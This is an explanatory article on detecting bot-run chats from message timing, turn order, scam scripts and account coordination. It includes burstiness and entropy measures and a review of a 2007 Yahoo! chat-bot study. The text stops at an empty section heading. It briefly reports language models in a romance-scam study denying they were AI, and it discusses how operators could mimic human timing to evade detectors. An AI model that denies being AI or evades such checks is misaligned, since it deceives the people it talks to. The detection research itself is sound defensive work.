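# Detecting Machine-Run Conversations from Timing, Turns and Coordination

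## Signals in a conversation other than its words

Detecting machine-run conversations means working out whether software chose and sent one side's messages in an online exchange, with or without a person supervising. For years, wording often gave bots away because they repeated themselves, misread questions and sent everyone the same link. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write well enough to hide most of these signs. Researchers and platforms therefore also study interaction dynamics, the observable features of an exchange other than its wording. These include when messages arrive, their length and order, how much one depends on another, and how the sender's account connects to other accounts. Researchers and platforms use this evidence to detect spam, romance fraud and covert political campaigns, among other things.

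In an invented example, an account under the name Clara texts Tom, a stranger, to ask whether Anna is still free for dinner on Saturday. Tom replies that she has the wrong number. Clara apologises, thanks him for being nice about it and asks where he lives. When he says Leeds, she replies that she knows it from a work trip, and that she buys for a fashion label and makes a little extra from trading. Tom asks what she trades. Clara offers to show him and suggests that they move to a different app. Her English is fine and people do text wrong numbers, so the words alone may not reveal whether a machine is running the conversation.

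Here is the same exchange as the messaging service might log it.

| Time | Sender | Characters | Account links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02:10 | Clara | 41 | Shares a phone with 14 other accounts; together they write to 60 strangers in this minute |
| 19:09:47 | Tom | 29 | None |
| 19:10:29 | Clara | 94 | |
| 19:14:05 | Tom | 22 | None |
| 19:14:48 | Clara | 171 | |
| 19:36:20 | Tom | 17 | None |
| 19:37:01 | Clara | 212 | Nine of the 14 accounts send 205 to 220 characters at the same point in other chats |

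Clara answers after 42, 43 and 41 seconds, although her messages more than double in length. Tom takes from three and a half to more than twenty minutes to type a few words. Clara never sends two messages in a row and never leaves one unanswered. The log is strong evidence that somebody is running one procedure through fifteen accounts. It doesn't prove that Clara is a program, because a worker in a scam office who pastes prepared replies from a sheet could leave much the same log.

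### Why text detectors weaken on chat

A text detector judges from wording alone whether a machine wrote a passage. Many detectors score each token (a word or a piece of one) by how predictable it is to a language model, then average the scores. This average is noisy for short passages. If token scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* scores has standard deviation σ/√*n*, so average scores for human passages spread about four and a half times as widely at 10 tokens as at 200.

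In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) calculated how passage length affects a detector with a fixed threshold. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human passages at 200 tokens is 1.64 standard deviations above the human average. At 10 tokens, the same threshold is only 0.37 standard deviations above it, and their formula predicts that 36% of human passages will be flagged. They measured 29% with Binoculars, a detector that compares how two related models rate a text. Two other detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of human passages at that length, because the average human score drops in short passages, but they also missed more machine text. Resetting the threshold for each length corrects the false alarm rate, but the detector then catches few short machine passages. With this adjustment, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. The passages came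 from Wikipedia, news stories and product reviews, and there is no obvious reason why chat, with its slang and half-sentences, should be easier.

Chat messages are often about ten tokens long, which makes them hard to classify from their text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which measures machine-written text on Reddit, leaves out short messages and uses nine million comments that average 387 tokens. Someone judging a conversation can't leave them out, but joining the turns together helps. In *Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting*, Zhou and Rui (2026) got much better results from one standard detector on whole dialogues than on single turns, although a whole dialogue is available only after the conversation ends.

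Chat also mixes human and machine writing, since one side of a machine-run conversation is usually a person and a single message may have two authors. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people writing with and without a language model's help and labelled every token as human, machine or mixed in origin. A detector that must classify a whole text as "human" or "machine" cannot be right about much of this material. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that a writer who lets a model smooth a few sentences risks being accused of having written none of them.

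Wording is also easy to change. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) simulated a moderately capable manipulator by further training existing models on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets, at a cost of 3 cents to 26 dollars per model. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had correctly classified 94.5% of a balanced set of human and GPT-4o tweets. Against the retrained GPT-4o, its accuracy fell to 49.4%, no better than guessing. Human readers scored 54%. Even a detector trained on the retrained model's own output, which no real defender can count on having, reached only 71.6%.

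Some evidence supports detection from wording. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had language models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users and trained detectors on the results. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine message above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. On messages of up to 50 characters, ready-made detectors scored around 0.6 and the purpose-trained ones about 0.92. On real bot accounts from 2023, which were not in the training data, the best of their detectors scored only 0.72 per message, but averaging scores over 20 messages from one account raised a detector of this kind to about 0.97. Those bots had revealed themselves in their own posts, so they were probably easy cases. Wording is therefore still useful when a defender has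 many messages from one account and training data that resemble the output of the model used by the operator (whoever runs the automated accounts). Tom has neither, since he has only four messages from Clara and doesn't know what wrote them.

### What may be on the other side

The simplest machine-run account follows a fixed script, sending prepared messages in a set order and perhaps choosing among them by keyword. Eliza, a 1960s program that turned its users' sentences into questions, worked on keywords and can still fool a modern text detector. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), GPTZero picked it out in only 59% of paired dialogues, against 50% for guessing, apparently because Eliza's wording does not resemble a language model's. Human readers quickly recognize scripts by their repetition.

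A reply-triggered bot sends a message only in response to someone else's. The term refers only to when the bot writes, so its messages may be stock phrases or come from a language model. A language-model account passes the conversation so far to a model and sends back whatever the model produces. Its sentences are new each time, but in the basic version, ordinary code still determines when to send them, and that code may be as crude as the code bots used in 2010.

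An AI agent is a language model that acts on its own through tools such as a browser or a messaging account, so it can decide whether and when to write as well as what to write. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes a worrying form of this, in which many agents with lasting identities and memories pursue a common goal, vary their tone and adapt to the reactions they get, with little human oversight. In August 2026, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* stated that the company had not yet seen hostile groups use agents on a large scale.

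Hybrid accounts, run jointly by a person and software, are harder to classify. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes campaigns in which verified people post under their own names while an algorithm directs part of what they do, so there is no fake account to find. Fraud is often hybrid too. Meta found that scammers use AI at every stage of an operation but have not fully automated it, because someone still has to set up credible financial entities and move and launder the money. A victim may well talk to software for a week and then to a person on the day of payment. A detector that treats the whole chat as one author's work will then average the two authors' signals together.

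### Machine, deceptive, harmful

Whether a participant in a conversation is a machine, whether it deceives anyone and whether it does harm are three separate questions, and bot detection answers only the first. A shop's help assistant that introduces itself as software is a machine, but it deceives nobody and does no harm. In the scam compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, people lured by false job offers deceive and rob strangers under threat of violence, and a perfect bot detector would classify all of them as human.

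Dawkins and colleagues point out that in astroturfing, the faking of widespread support, the opinions may each be true or sincerely arguable, but the crowd behind them is fake. They add that machine-written text is not in itself a problem, since it helps people who write in a second language. Dycke and colleagues similarly distinguish a text's origin, which is a matter of fact, from whether that use of AI was acceptable, which depends on the rules in force.

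Screening a conversation for bad content may not reveal harm until late. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested three widely used content filters on romance scams in which the scammer gains a victim's affection before asking for money. All three consistently missed the scams, most likely because a chat between two people growing fond of each other contains nothing objectionable. The language models in the study also denied being AI, even under prompts that called for disclosure, so asking "are you a bot?" does not settle whether a machine is writing.

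### Four families of signal

Timing covers the intervals between messages and the time of day they are sent. The two most important intervals are the inter-message delay, between two successive messages from the same sender, and the response latency, between a partner's message and the reply. Clara's 42, 43 and 41 seconds are response latencies. Timing can help show whether a machine is sending the messages, because some rule has to trigger each one and a simple rule produces a regular pattern.

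Turn structure is the order of messages and how they depend on one another. It includes whether the account ever writes first, sends three short messages in a row, returns to something from yesterday, or lets a question drop. A bot built to send one message in response to each one it receives produces strict alternation, like that between Clara and Tom. Some polite people also text this way, and seven messages are far too few to tell the difference.

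An escalation script is a planned sequence of stages that moves a target from first contact to a harmful act. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, built an assistant for the messaging app Line that uses a language model to place a conversation within a seven-stage theory of romance scams and then warns the user. A person or program has to read the words to identify the stage, so this signal depends on language, unlike timing. Paraphrasing does not help the scammer much, though, because the scammer eventually has to bring up money. The signal helps detect harm but hardly helps tell whether a person or a machine is typing, since human scammers follow scripts too.

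Coordination means that several accounts act in ways that match more closely in time or target than independent users' actions would. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram channels for testing methods of detecting coordination, attributes the growing interest in it to sophisticated operations that mix automated and human accounts, which are missed when accounts are judged one at a time. Most methods have looked for identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or tight synchrony. Language models make it easy to avoid copied text, but they don't hide the fact that fifteen accounts share one phone. Coordination is the type of signal most closely related to deception, though independent users can also appear coordinated, as when fans of a football club post the same thing in the same minute.

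### Who can see what

Tom sees all of one conversation, including the wording, the order of messages, the delays, and whether the app shows Clara as typing. He can also send an active probe, a message whose only purpose is to see how the other side reacts. He cannot see the other fourteen accounts. Meta divides a scam into five stages: building infrastructure, preparing accounts and websites, engaging the target, executing the theft, and cleaning up. Tom sees only the third and fourth.

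A messaging platform holds the send times of all its accounts, along with their devices, network addresses and registration records. The Next Web (2019) reported that WhatsApp checked whether a new account showed the "typing…" indicator and whether it sent 100 messages in 10 seconds within five minutes of registering. It also reported that 20% of the two million accounts WhatsApp banned each month were banned at registration, before they had messaged anyone. These checks do not need message content, which WhatsApp's encryption keeps the company from reading. Checks that need the words have to run on the recipient's phone. Meta (2026) describes Scam Alert, a WhatsApp feature in which a small model on the phone examines messages from people outside the user's contacts for conversational structure and wording typical of scams. The result stays on the phone unless the user chooses to report it.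 Even a platform has no timing, turns or script to examine in accounts that an operator creates and then leaves idle.

Outside researchers have the least access to these signals. They can collect public posts and their times, which is enough to study posting rhythm and some coordination, but companies keep device records to themselves, and researchers see private chats only when a participant shares them. Their access has also been shrinking. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that platforms now make account data hard to obtain, and Dawkins and colleagues drew their human tweets from collections that predate the paywall on Twitter's research access. As a result, the people who publish methods seldom have the best data, which is held by companies that publish few details of their own methods.

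### False positives and base rates

Anyone looking for bots will sometimes flag a real person. The false positive rate is the share of real people whom a test wrongly flags. Whether a rate of 1% is small depends on the base rate, which is the share of accounts that are bots.

A test that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people will flag mostly people if bots are rare enough. If 2% of 10,000 accounts are bots, the test catches 180 of the 200 bots and flags 98 of the 9,800 people, so 65% of its 278 flags are correct. If only 0.1% are bots, it catches 9 of the 10 bots and flags about 100 of the 9,990 people, so roughly 8% of its flags are correct. To get back to 65% at this lower base rate, the test would have to flag no more than about one person in 2,000.

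Published accuracy figures don't show this. Half the texts in Dawkins and colleagues' test sets were machine-written, and with that mix 99% of the flags from the test above would be correct. Accuracy can also mislead when bots are rare. If 0.1% of accounts were bots, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

A flag can be made more reliable by applying the test where bots are common. Among accounts less than a week old that have just written to dozens of strangers, the base rate is presumably far above 0.1%, and the same test becomes useful. Requiring two signals can also help. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the two together catch 8 of the 10 bots and wrongly flag one of the 9,990 people. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Someone who answers customers all day from saved templates will look mechanical in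 both response latency and turn structure, so tests of those two signals may count one oddity twice. Shared devices also have innocent causes, such as a family tablet, but these differ from the causes of mechanical timing. Agreement between timing and account links is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two measures of timing.

A test with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a real person in each conversation, independently each time, will flag 63% of real people at least once over a hundred conversations. Trokhymovych and colleagues ask that nobody use their detectors for automatic bans and that a person review any penalty. At a base rate of 0.1%, that reviewer would spend more than 90% of the time clearing innocent users.

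## Theory: what timing can reveal and how many messages it takes

Timing can reveal a machine only if people and machines time their messages differently. The simplest model of human activity is a Poisson process, in which a person is equally likely to act at every moment, whatever they did before. The intervals between actions then follow an exponential distribution, so gaps much longer than the average are very rare. If someone's messages followed this model and came ten minutes apart on average, only about one gap in 22,000 would be longer than 100 minutes.

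Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, studied the emails of several thousand people and found that they tended to send several in quick succession and then none for a long time. The probability of an interval of length τ between one person's emails fell roughly as 1/τ. Under this heavy-tailed distribution, intervals of 1 to 10 minutes are as common as those of 10 to 100 minutes or 100 to 1,000 minutes. Instant messages followed a similar pattern.

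Barabási's explanation is that people choose what to do next by priority. In his model, a person keeps a short list of tasks, always does the most urgent one and then adds a new one. Urgent tasks are done almost at once, while a trivial one may wait behind a long series of more urgent ones. Simulated waiting times followed the same 1/τ law as the emails, even with only two tasks on the list. When the simulated person picked tasks at random, the waiting times became exponential and the very long waits disappeared. The email user's reply times also followed the 1/τ law and did not depend on the size of the email.

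On this account, a program that only answers messages should lack the long gaps, but so should some people. The model predicts thin-tailed, machine-like waiting times for someone at a help desk who answers customers in order of arrival, because that person isn't choosing by priority.

*Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) reviews other explanations, including external factors, most obviously sleep, and models in which recent activity makes further activity more likely. These causes can operate together, and a detector needs only the resulting pattern.

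People also reply quickly much of the time. *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) analyses 12.7 million replies from Korean messaging data, of which about 60% were effectively instant and about 24% took more than a minute. Email is slower, but *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) reports that the most common reply time is two minutes and that over 90% of replies arrive within a day. A quick reply is therefore weak evidence of a machine, though an account that never replies slowly is more suspicious.

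### Measuring regularity

The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of a set of intervals, σ, divided by their mean, μ. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and memory in complex systems*, converted it into a burstiness parameter that runs from −1 to 1:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

A fixed timer has σ = 0, so its CoV is 0 and B is −1. Independent random events have σ = μ, which gives a CoV of 1 and B = 0. Human messaging is usually burstier, with a CoV above 1 and B above 0.

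Suppose an operator tries to look natural by drawing each delay uniformly at random between 45 and 125 seconds. The mean is 85 seconds. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, here 80/3.46 = 23.1 seconds. The CoV is 23.1/85 = 0.27, and B is (23.1 − 85)/(23.1 + 85) = −0.57.

| Timing | CoV | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 0 | −1 |
| Clara's response latencies (42, 43 and 41 seconds) | 0.02 | −0.96 |
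| Random delay between 45 and 125 seconds | 0.27 | −0.57 |
| Independent random events | 1 | 0 |
| Edits by one of Wikipedia's most active editors | 22 | 0.91 |

The Wikipedia figure comes from Karsai and Jo, who analysed about 1.1 million edits. Goh and Barabási found high values of B for email, phone calls, library loans and printing. They found a value of −0.69 for the heartbeats of healthy people, so the B of the operator's random delay is closer to that of a heartbeat than to that of email.

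Both measures are misleading when there are few messages. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, showed that the CoV of *n* intervals cannot exceed √(*n* − 1), so ten intervals can never give a B above 0.5. Random timing also gives a lower CoV in short samples, typically √((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)). They proposed a measure that corrects for *n* and applied it to 5.5 million Twitter accounts, where the cap on B was clear among users with few tweets.

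Sleep distorts the CoV too. A bot that sends 40 messages a day on a rigid timer, one every 25 minutes or so, and stops for eight hours at night has a CoV of about 2, well into the human range, because of the single long gap. Within the day its CoV is 0, so an analyst should measure intervals within a session as well as across days. Neither measure depends on the order of the intervals. Goh and Barabási reordered one random sequence to put short intervals next to short ones, which made it look far burstier without changing B.

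### Borrowed timing

Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues recorded 14 types of bots on a commercial chat network in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, including some that send messages in response to other users. If such a bot answers quickly, the delays between its messages follow its partner's timing and look human.

In Clara's log, for example, the delays between her messages are 499, 259 and 1,333 seconds, with a CoV of 0.66. Kim and Jo's formula gives 0.71 for three intervals between random events, so by this measure Clara's timing looks random rather than mechanical. But each delay is the sum of Tom's reply time (457, 216 and 1,292 seconds) and Clara's (42, 43 and 41 seconds), so nearly all the variation comes from Tom.

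If the two sides' latencies are independent, the CoV of the bot's inter-message delays is

√(σ_p² + σ_b²) / (μ_p + μ_b)

where *p* stands for the partner and *b* for the bot. When the bot is fast and regular, σ_b and μ_b are small and the result is close to the partner's own CoV. When the bot is slow and regular, its habits show again. If Clara waited exactly an hour before each reply, her CoV would fall to 0.11.

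Timing can therefore reveal a quick reply-triggered bot only through its response latency. Measuring that latency requires both sides of the conversation, which Barabási, Goh and Vazquez had for an email user in their *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*. An analyst who has only one account's send times cannot separate the bot's rhythm from its partners'.

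An undisguised language model's latency differs from a person's in size and in what it depends on. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports a median latency of 6 seconds across more than five million chatbot replies, and a reply twice as long took about one and a half times as long to arrive. *ShareChat* (2025) gives ChatGPT a mean response time of 18.4 seconds and its users 1,580 seconds. The length of the chatbot's message explained very little of how long an individual user took to respond, much as Barabási found for email. These users were talking to a chatbot and may take longer breaks than they would with a friend. Clara's latency matches neither pattern, since it barely varies and does not grow with the length of her messages. A simple rule that sends each reply a set time after Tom's message would produce this latency.

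### How many messages a test needs

A single latency is rarely enough to identify a sender as a bot or a person, so a detector has to add up evidence over several messages. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, described in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each message, the analyst divides the probability of the observed latency if the sender is a bot by its probability if the sender is a person, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The analyst declares a bot if the total rises above an upper threshold, declares a person if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise waits for another message.

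For a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the upper threshold is ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50 and the lower is ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29. The total for a bot ends near 4.50 nine times in ten and near −2.29 otherwise, so its average final value is 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82 nats (units of natural logarithm). If each message adds 0.1 nats on average, multiplying the odds of a bot by about 1.1, the test needs 3.82/0.1 ≈ 38 messages. If mimicry cuts the evidence per message tenfold, it needs about 380. When the sender is a person and each message lowers the total by 0.1 nats on average, the test clears them after about 22 messages.

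To see what sort of bot yields 0.1 nats, we can assume for simplicity that a person's latencies follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 85 seconds. Real latencies have heavier tails, so these figures are only illustrative.

| How the bot chooses its delay | Evidence per message | Messages needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 45 and 125 seconds | 1.06 nats | 4 |
| Exponentially, with a mean of 52.5 seconds | 0.10 nats | 38 |
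| Exponentially, with a mean of 73.5 seconds | 0.01 nats | 380 |
| Exactly like the person | 0 | No number is enough |

The bot in the top row matches the person's average latency but is the easiest to detect, because 64% of the person's latencies fall outside its range. An operator gains more from copying the shape of the human latency distribution than from copying its average.

A much lower false positive rate requires relatively few extra messages. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, states the rule that a sequential test needs about ln(1/α) observations divided by the evidence per observation, where α is the false positive rate. Because of the logarithm, cutting false positives from 1% to 0.05% (the rate needed when only 0.1% of accounts are bots) raises the requirement from 38 messages to about 65. Wald and Wolfowitz proved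 in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

That proof assumes that the analyst knows both distributions exactly. Zhang, Mei and Cummings (2022), in *Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians*, add that the formula for the number of observations requires independent, identically distributed data. Chat breaks both conditions. A person's replies during one train journey resemble each other, so 38 of them provide less evidence than 38 spread over a month. People also adjust to whoever they are talking to. In *Stephanie2* (2026), people took an average of 10.5 seconds to reply to an agent that had learned to pause and 6.5 seconds to reply to its predecessor.

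*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) develops a test that doesn't require known distributions. It compares the score of each new text with the score of a randomly chosen human text and bets on the difference, starting with a stake of 1. The analyst declares the account machine-run if the stake reaches 100. If the account's average score matches the human average, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%, however long the analyst watches. The scores in the paper's experiments came from text detectors, but the same calculation would work with latencies.

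The guarantee protects only people whose average matches that of the comparison group. The test will eventually flag anyone else, including a person who habitually answers within ten seconds, and more data makes this error more likely. A safer design would compare an account with several kinds of people, including fast repliers and help-desk staff, and flag it only if it resembles none of them. Each message would then provide less evidence, so the test would need more messages.

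### The limit set by imitation

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If bots and people are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can reach from one observation is ½(1 − TV), so at a distance of 0 it can do no better than guessing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives this formula for text, and it applies equally to latencies. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives a related bound, under which the share of machines caught can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. In the example above, the distance between the person and the bot with a mean delay of 73.5 seconds is about 0.05, so no detector can catch more than about 6% of such bots from a single reply while wrongly flagging 1% of people.

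Repeated observations get around this bound as long as the distance is not zero. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that, with many independent samples from one account, the distance between the combined distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed grows as 1/δ², where δ is the distance for a single sample, so halving δ quadruples the messages required. If an operator samples perfectly from human latencies, δ is 0 and latency is useless for detection, however many messages the defender collects.

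Human message timing is easy to imitate roughly. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put a language-model agent into 21 online games of Mafia, in which players talk and vote out suspects. The agent repeatedly decided whether to speak, and it waited one second per word before sending a message to simulate typing. Its delays closely matched those of human players, with slightly less variation. The players knew that one of them was an AI but identified it only 59.6% of the time. A simple classifier, however, separated the agent's messages from human ones almost perfectly by their content. The agent used a small model and wrote messages more than twice as long as the players', so a better model might also have been harder to detect from its wording.

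Perfect imitation is harder, because human timing has structure beyond the distribution of intervals. Karsai and Jo describe bursty trains, runs of events in which each follows the last within a set window, such as five minutes. If an operator draws every interval independently, very long trains are exponentially rare. The Wikipedia editor's train lengths had a heavy tail, although neighbouring intervals were almost uncorrelated. A bot that drew each interval independently from the editor's distribution would match the editor's CoV and B but not the train lengths. Replaying a real person's recorded timing would preserve the trains, but the pauses would be unrelated to what the partner had just said.

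### Whether human timing limits scale

Defenders can argue that matching every signal at once limits how many messages an operator can send. A person who answers one message a minute for eight hours sends 480 replies. An account that sends 20 replies a day in each of 200 chats sends 4,000, a total that does not look human even if the delay before each reply does.

The argument doesn't work within a single chat, because software can wait in 200 chats at the same time. Delaying every reply by ten minutes doesn't reduce the number of messages. Tom would see 20 replies a day at believable intervals. Only someone with access to all the account's chats, usually the platform, can see that one person could hardly have written all the messages.

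Whether one person could handle 4,000 messages in a day depends on their length. The human players in Eckhaus and colleagues' games averaged 4.19 words per message. Reading and answering 4,000 messages of that length would take just under six hours at their agent's typing speed and the mean reading speed of 238 words per minute that *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) assumes for simulated users. That is implausible for someone who also has to think, but not impossible. Clara's messages average 130 characters, or about 26 words, and typing 4,000 of them at the same speed would take 29 hours. Even that volume rules out only a single typist, because several workers taking shifts, or one who pastes prepared replies, could reach it without any AI.

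Operators can also split the work across accounts. If nine accounts handle about 22 chats each, each account sends some 440 replies a day, which one busy person could manage. The total number of messages stays the same, but the nine accounts must look unrelated, so detecting them depends partly on finding signs of coordination instead of timing. A fraudster who wants only a couple of dozen well-chosen victims doesn't need to split the work. The capacity argument therefore works best against mass messaging from a few accounts.

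High volume also hurts the operator by giving the defender more evidence. At 0.01 nats per message, Tom would need 19 days of chat to collect 380 replies. A platform that pools all 200 chats collects that many in less than two and a half hours, or in less than a day if it pools only the chats from one of the nine smaller accounts. Pooling helps only if the same flaw in the imitation recurs across chats, which is likely when one program runs them all.

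## Chat logs: message timing and message size

In 2007, spam bots filled Yahoo!'s public chat rooms and sometimes outnumbered the people in them. Gianvecchio and colleagues used logs from these rooms to test whether regular timing reveals bots in practice, and added message size as a second signal. The bots in their 2008 study were far cruder than today's, but spammers ran them for money and tried to keep them from being noticed, so the logs are a fairer test than bots built in a laboratory.

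### The Yahoo! rooms and their bots

The researchers collected 1,440 hours of logs from 21 rooms in August and November 2007. They skipped September and October because Yahoo! had started to require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and had changed its software at the same time. Bots largely disappeared for some weeks but were back by early October, possibly because their operators solved the puzzles by hand.

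Someone then read the logs for about 100 hours and labelled each user as human, bot or ambiguous. Users counted as human if they gave specific, intelligent replies to others. They counted as bots if they lacked such replies, repeated phrases or linked to spam. Ambiguous users wrote in other languages, made no sense or did not communicate. This left 342,696 human messages and about 87,000 bot messages.

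The ground truth is therefore one reader's judgement. The researchers trusted it because no program of the time could sustain an open-ended conversation. Any bot that fooled the reader would have been labelled human, and leaving out the ambiguous users removed some of the hardest cases.

The person who read the chat logs found 14 types of bot, which the researchers sorted into four groups. The types differed in what triggered a message and in how they disguised the text. Some added random letters or swapped synonyms into a template, and others broke long messages into pieces.

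- **Periodic bots** posted on a fixed timer, usually of about 40, 105 or 160 seconds.
- **Random bots** varied the delay. Some chose among 40, 64 and 88 seconds, and others picked any value between 45 and 125 seconds, the range used in the worked examples above.
- **Responder bots** were reply-triggered. A question mark in someone's message, for example, might prompt a vague answer with a link. The researchers obtained the settings file of one such bot, which let its operator choose a typing speed, so that longer answers took longer, and a probability of answering at all.
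- **Replay bots** posted on a timer but mixed in lines that people had typed elsewhere.

People's delays had the heavy tail that Barabási found in email. Most of their messages were short, and the number of messages fell exponentially with length, implying a mean of about 29 characters. Replay bots came close, with a mean of about 36, because they copied people's messages.

### Entropy, step by step

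The researchers needed a number for how predictable an account is. They used entropy, which is 0 for something that never varies and rises as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

The calculation starts with the delays between 100 messages. The analyst sorts them into bins whose edges divide delays from human chat into roughly equal shares. The edges can't be fitted to each account separately, because that would make every account look evenly spread. The formula then uses the share of an account's delays in each bin as an estimate of that bin's probability.

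Suppose human delays split into fifths at 10, 25, 60 and 150 seconds (invented numbers). A person who uses all five bins equally scores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of entropy. A bot on a 40-second timer puts every delay in the 25–60 bin and scores 0. A bot that picks delays evenly between 45 and 125 seconds uses only two bins, with 19% of its delays in the 25–60 bin and 81% in the next, and scores 0.70 bits.

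This first-order entropy ignores the order of the items. Take two accounts that each send five short messages (S) and four long ones (L):

- Account A: S L S L S L S L S
- Account B: S S L S L L L S S

Both accounts have a first-order entropy of 0.99 bits, but A's messages always alternate between long and short, so the size category of the next one is predictable. Conditional entropy (CE) measures the uncertainty that remains about an item once the preceding ones are known. It equals the entropy of sequences of length *m* minus the entropy of sequences of length *m* − 1. For pairs of messages in account A, CE is 0.

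The entropy rate is the value that CE approaches as *m* grows without limit. Nobody can measure it from 100 messages, because sequences soon stop repeating as they get longer. Account B contains six sequences of four messages, and each starts with a different run of three. The first three messages therefore appear to determine the fourth, and CE falls to 0 as though B were a machine.

The researchers therefore used the corrected conditional entropy (CCE), a measure first developed for signals from the nervous system:

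CCE = CE + (share of sequences that occur only once) × first-order entropy

The estimate of the entropy rate is the lowest CCE over all values of *m*.

| Sequence length *m* | A: CCE | B: CE | B: share occurring once | B: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.86 | 100% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.99 |

The lowest value is 0 for A and 0.99 for B, so the measure separates two accounts that first-order entropy could not.

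The two measures need different numbers of bins. The researchers used 256 for first-order entropy, since narrow bins make it easier to detect a bot that uses only a few values. They used five for CCE because five bins allow only 25 different pairs, so many pairs repeat within 100 messages. With 256 bins there would be 65,536 possible pairs, and almost none would occur twice.

Applying both measures to delays and to message sizes gives four tests. For each test, the researchers scored the first half of the human logs and set the cutoff so that about 1% of those samples fell below it. This required no examples of bots. They then scored the second half of all the logs and counted a sample as a bot if it fell below any of the four cutoffs.

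### What each test caught

The table gives the number of 100-message samples that each test flagged.

| Source of samples | Samples | Delay entropy | Delay CCE | Size entropy | Size CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic bots, August | 121 | 121 | 121 | 92 | 77 |
| Random bots, August | 68 | 68 | 49 | 7 | 8 |
| Responder bots, August | 30 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Periodic bots, November | 51 | 51 | 51 | 46 | 51 |
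| Random bots, November | 109 | 109 | 109 | 34 | 6 |
| Replay bots, November | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 1,713 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 11 |

Together the tests caught all 419 bot samples and wrongly flagged 17 of the 1,713 human ones, or 1%.

Timing tests detected every bot that ran on a timer, including those that randomized it. They rarely detected responder bots, whose delays followed the timing of the people who triggered them. Message-size tests did detect responder bots, because the length of one message partly predicted the length of the next. The paper does not explain this pattern, but its sample transcript shows a responder bot mixing short quips with long messages full of links. The size tests detected no replay bots, because their copied lines had human lengths, but the timing tests detected all of them because they ran on timers.

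The perfect total is weaker evidence than it looks. For responder bots, it depends almost entirely on one test and 30 samples from a single month. The 419 samples are also 100-message stretches from only 14 kinds of program, not 419 separate bots.

The four tests raised 36 false alarms in all, but these fell on only 17 samples, so people who looked regular on one test often looked regular on another. This overlap kept the combined false positive rate near 1%.

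The human samples may not represent individual people either. Half of the human logs is about 171,350 messages, and 1,713 samples of 100 messages use nearly all of them. Since many people must have sent fewer than 100 messages, some samples probably combine several people's messages. Mixing people raises entropy, so the tests may flag a single person with steady habits more than 1% of the time.

About one in five samples came from bots, so 96% of the flags were correct. That share would fall sharply if bots were rarer.

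### The new bots of November

The researchers also built a content classifier, a program that learned from labelled messages which pairs of nearby words bots tend to use. It needed 25 messages instead of 100. After training on the August logs, it caught every August bot without flagging any human sample.

In November the same classifier caught 14 of 51 periodic samples (27%) and 1 of 40 replay samples (3%). New bots wrote 62% of the messages from periodic bots, and replay bots did not exist in August. The classifier still caught 104 of 109 random samples, because the random bots had kept some of their old wording even though operators had upgraded about half of them. After the researchers retrained it on logs from both months, it caught every bot sample.

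The entropy tests needed no retraining because their cutoffs were based on human behavior. A spammer could write new advertisements overnight, but the new bots still ran on timers, and their delays varied less than a person's.

The researchers combined the two methods by using the entropy tests to label training data for the content classifier. Trained this way, with no human reader involved, the classifier caught all 419 bot samples and wrongly flagged one human sample. The entropy tests mislabelled some people as bots, but this did little harm because the classifier learned only from repeated phrases. A bot's messages repeated the same phrases, while the mislabelled people's messages had none in common.

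### Better conversation and borrowed lengths

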